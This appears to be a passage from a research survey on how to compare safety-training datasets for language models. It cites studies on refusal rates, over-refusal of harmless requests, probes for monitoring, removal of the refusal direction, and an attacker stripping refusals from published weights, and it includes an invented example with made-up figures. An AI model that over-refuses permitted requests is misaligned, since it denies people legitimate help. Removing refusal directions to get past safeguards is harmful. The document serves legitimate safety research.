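An experiment by Kim and Kim shows how to check whether a model would learn a suspected substitute. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests with replies that gave only reasons, then repeated the training with a stock refusal line added to the replies for requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests about shooting, compared with 88% without the added lines. When the lines were added for other words instead, the rate stayed at 88–90%. The effect was less specific for "money", where adding the line for any of the other words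 also cut the rate, from 60% to 42%.

The narrow and broad datasets need the same balance of harmful and harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into the ordinary fine-tuning of a Mistral model. When they cut the share of harmful requests among the 500 from 70% to 50%, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, and its compliance rate on harmful ones rose by 1 to 6 points. If the broad dataset also has a larger share of harmless requests, the developer can't tell whether breadth or balance changed the model's behavior.

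The training method matters at least as much. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 251,334 human moral judgements in two ways. Direct preference optimization taught models to state the judgements, but hardly changed how they represented moral concepts. It also raised Qwen3 8B's compliance with harmful requests by 11 points. The paper's own method trained models to have similar activations for actions that people judge alike, and compliance fell from 26% to 15%. A control with shuffled judgements produced about a fifth of that improvement, so some of it did not depend on the content of the data.

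### Equal training and repeated runs

Longer training can change the result by itself. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and less common after that. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), the rate of harmful replies rose or stayed level with more passes. If a model trained longer on one dataset than on the other, either pattern could be mistaken for an effect of breadth.

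The order of the data matters too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained a Llama model on the same three tasks in six different orders, without safety examples. Depending on the order, the final model complied with 20% to 52% of harmful requests.

Training runs differ even when the data and settings are identical. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of a small Llama model that differed only in the random seed, and at one point in training the copies fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. The same copy also scored differently on repeated tests when its replies were sampled at random. If a broad and a narrow dataset were equally good, every run on the broad one would still beat every run on the narrow one by chance 1 time in 6 with two runs each, 1 in 20 with three, and 1 in 252 with five.

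Developers should also decide what varies between runs. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a new seed by default changes the training sample, the test prompts, and the order of the data. Keeping the test prompts fixed makes it easier to see what the training did.

### Measuring behaviour more than one way

A refusal score and a harmfulness score can disagree. *Refusal Localizes* reports that a refusal check and Llama Guard, a model that labels replies as safe or unsafe, disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies (about 11%). A reply can be harmless without refusing, and a broken model that repeats one apologetic phrase can be mistaken for a careful one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the two kinds of score could move in opposite directions as training continued.

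The choice of test questions can also change which model appears safer. After training on school mathematics, one of their Llama models was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Some of their models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions and replied to safety questions with a single letter, which Llama Guard often labelled unsafe. The researchers therefore recommend always measuring perplexity, which helps to detect incoherent replies. Reading a sample of the replies would also reveal the single-letter answers.

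### Matching behaviour before looking inside

Two models given the same amount of training will rarely behave identically, so the developer needs two comparisons. Comparing the models after equal training shows which dataset produces better behaviour. The developer also needs to compare models that behave alike, as Labunets did with models that had similar refusal rates, to see whether their internals differ for some reason other than one model refusing more.

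*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found such differences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 1,000 harmful replies, then gave it and an unaltered copy the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers translated each copy's activations into words and counted how many of the top 20 described harmful goals or methods. The copy trained on harmful replies had slightly more, by an average of 0.11 words in the 4-billion-parameter model. It also relapsed faster at first when the researchers trained both copies on new harmful examples. The pattern appeared in three sizes of model, with three runs each.

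An internal score can't replace the behavioural one. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how well activations separated harmful prompts in 14 models. This measure had a correlation of −0.55 with compliance, so it accounted for only about 30% of the variation in compliance across models.

A stable refusal direction also doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained one Mistral model to imitate its original predictions on the safety examples. Its refusal direction barely moved (cosine 0.98), but it complied with 47% of harmful requests. A second model, trained on the written safe replies, complied with only 1%, although its direction moved much further (cosine 0.72). In Llama, removing the original refusal direction had eliminated 69% of refusals. The Llama model that kept refusing without its refusal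 direction still had a direction similar to the original (cosine 0.83).

### The closest published comparisons

No known study has carried out this whole procedure, but two studies from 2026 varied value or safety data and measured both the models' behaviour and some aspect of their internals.

Kim and Kim kept the harmful requests fixed and changed the replies. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then answered harmless requests that sound alarming.

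| Replies to harmful requests in training | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| One fixed style of refusal line, then a reason | 39% |
| Fifteen styles of refusal line, then a reason | 55% |
| Reason only | 71% |
| Reason only, reworded to be generic | 66% |
| Reason only, reworded to name the specific request | 80% |

Compliance with the main set of harmful requests stayed between 2% and 4%. Varying the refusal line therefore helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones that contain alarming words, but removing the line helped more.

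They also looked at which words in a harmless prompt most influenced the start of the reply. In the model trained on reasons alone, the most influential words were meaningful in 78 of 79 cases. In the model trained on the fixed refusal line, they were meaningful in 7 cases and merely risky-sounding in 48. This is good evidence that the training replies changed what the model relied on. But the reported results don't include these counts for the model trained on fifteen styles, and the method doesn't test whether a probe could find a value.

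Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 66 values from Claude's constitution, one value at a time, using either 5,000 conversations or 4,000 preference pairs for each. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. They scored each improvement as the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed. If a model's responses favor honesty in 60% of cases before training and 80% after, the score is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

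One way to predict how training on one value will affect another is to compare the model's internal representations of the two. The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, out of a maximum of 0.89 for any such similarity score. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05.

They also trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values. After a planted reply violated a model's values, the model kept to them more reliably if the six values had similar representations (correlation 0.43). Broadening a dataset by combining very different values may therefore make each value less robust. But they took all the representations from models that had not yet had the value training, so their results can't show whether any dataset made a value more legible. They also didn't compare narrow and broad data for the same value.

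### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer wants a model that declines to help people hurt others, and plans to monitor it with a probe. If the model learns to respond to something other than harm, the likely candidates are violent wording and the topic of weapons.

The two datasets differ only in the reasons given for refusing. Each has 8,000 conversations with the same prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar to the harmful ones. The replies to harmless prompts are identical, and the refusals have the same opening and length. Every refusal in the narrow dataset gives the same general reason, while each refusal in the broad one explains what is wrong with that particular request.

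The developer trains five models on each dataset. The test requests cover eight kinds of harm that are in neither dataset, such as arson and stalking, and each kind is paired with harmless requests on the same topic. For each model, the developer fits a probe on four of these kinds and tests it on the other four. For the causal test, the developer removes the probe's direction and counts how many requests the model still refuses. In the self-report test, each model predicts which new requests it will refuse.

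Before seeing any results, the developer decides to choose the broad dataset if its probes score at least 0.05 higher on average than the narrow dataset's, the two datasets' runs don't overlap in score, and the models trained on the broad dataset don't refuse harmless requests more often.

| Measure | Narrow: average (range) | Broad: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| *After equal training* | | |
| Harmful requests refused | 94% (92–96%) | 95% (93–97%) |
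| Harmless requests refused | 22% (18–26%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| *Versions that refuse 90% of harmful requests* | | |
| Harmless requests refused | 12% (10–14%) | 11% (9–13%) |
| Probe on new kinds of harm (AUROC) | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) | 0.86 (0.83–0.89) |
| Harmful requests refused without the probe's direction | 30% (24–37%) | 63% (56–70%) |
| Harmful requests refused without a random direction | 88% (86–90%) | 89% (87–90%) |
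| Correct predictions of own refusals | 71% (66–75%) | 73% (68–78%) |

Probes score higher after training on the broad dataset than on the narrow one. A probe fitted on the original model, before any safety training, scores 0.72, so the narrow dataset made the model's values barely more legible than they already were.

The broad dataset does worse on the causal test. Removing the probe's direction eliminates 1 − 30/90 = 67% of refusals in the narrow models but only 30% in the broad ones. The two sets of models score the same on the self-report test. A different model predicts the same refusals correctly 72% of the time, so neither set shows any special ability to predict its own refusals.

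The developer should choose the broad dataset under the rule set in advance, because they plan to monitor unfamiliar requests with a probe. They still can't claim that the probe detects what makes the model refuse, since most refusals don't depend on the probe's direction. Removing several directions at once would show whether a small group of them accounts for the remaining refusals.

The same table could favour the narrow dataset if the developer had a different plan. A developer who wanted to adjust refusals by steering along one direction would have more control with the narrow models. A developer who planned to publish the weights might see the broad models' causal result as an advantage, because an attacker who removed that direction would leave most refusals in place.

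### Signs of false success

If a model improves only in scenarios like its training data, as with Anthropic's synthetic honeypots, it may have learned a response to those scenarios. In the invented example, the developer should suspect this if the broad models did much better than the narrow ones on the kinds of harm in the dataset but no better on arson and stalking.

If a probe does well on familiar kinds of harm and poorly on new ones, it may be detecting the topic rather than harm in general. Models seem to represent particular kinds of harm separately. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found that when researchers subtracted the general harm direction from the direction for one kind of harm, the remainder could still encode harmfulness and cause refusals. A probe fitted on too few kinds of harm could rely on these specific signals. Matched prompts help expose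 this problem. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers built 213 groups of prompts in which the requests to refuse and the requests to answer share a topic and format.

The type of probe matters too, and the type that does best on familiar data can do worse on new data. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) tested probes on whole collections of prompts left out of the fitting. Probes that used simple differences between averages across many layers reached an AUROC of 0.89 on these collections, against 0.84 for the best single-layer probe, although they had done worse than that probe on familiar data.

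A dataset can look safer than it is when the model trained on it also refuses more harmless requests. The Mistral model that complied with only 1% of harmful requests also refused 66% of difficult harmless ones, up from 13% before fine-tuning. Causal tests have the same problem. When Joad and colleagues steered models towards refusal, the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests was largest at moderate strengths and closed as the strength increased, so developers should test several strengths.
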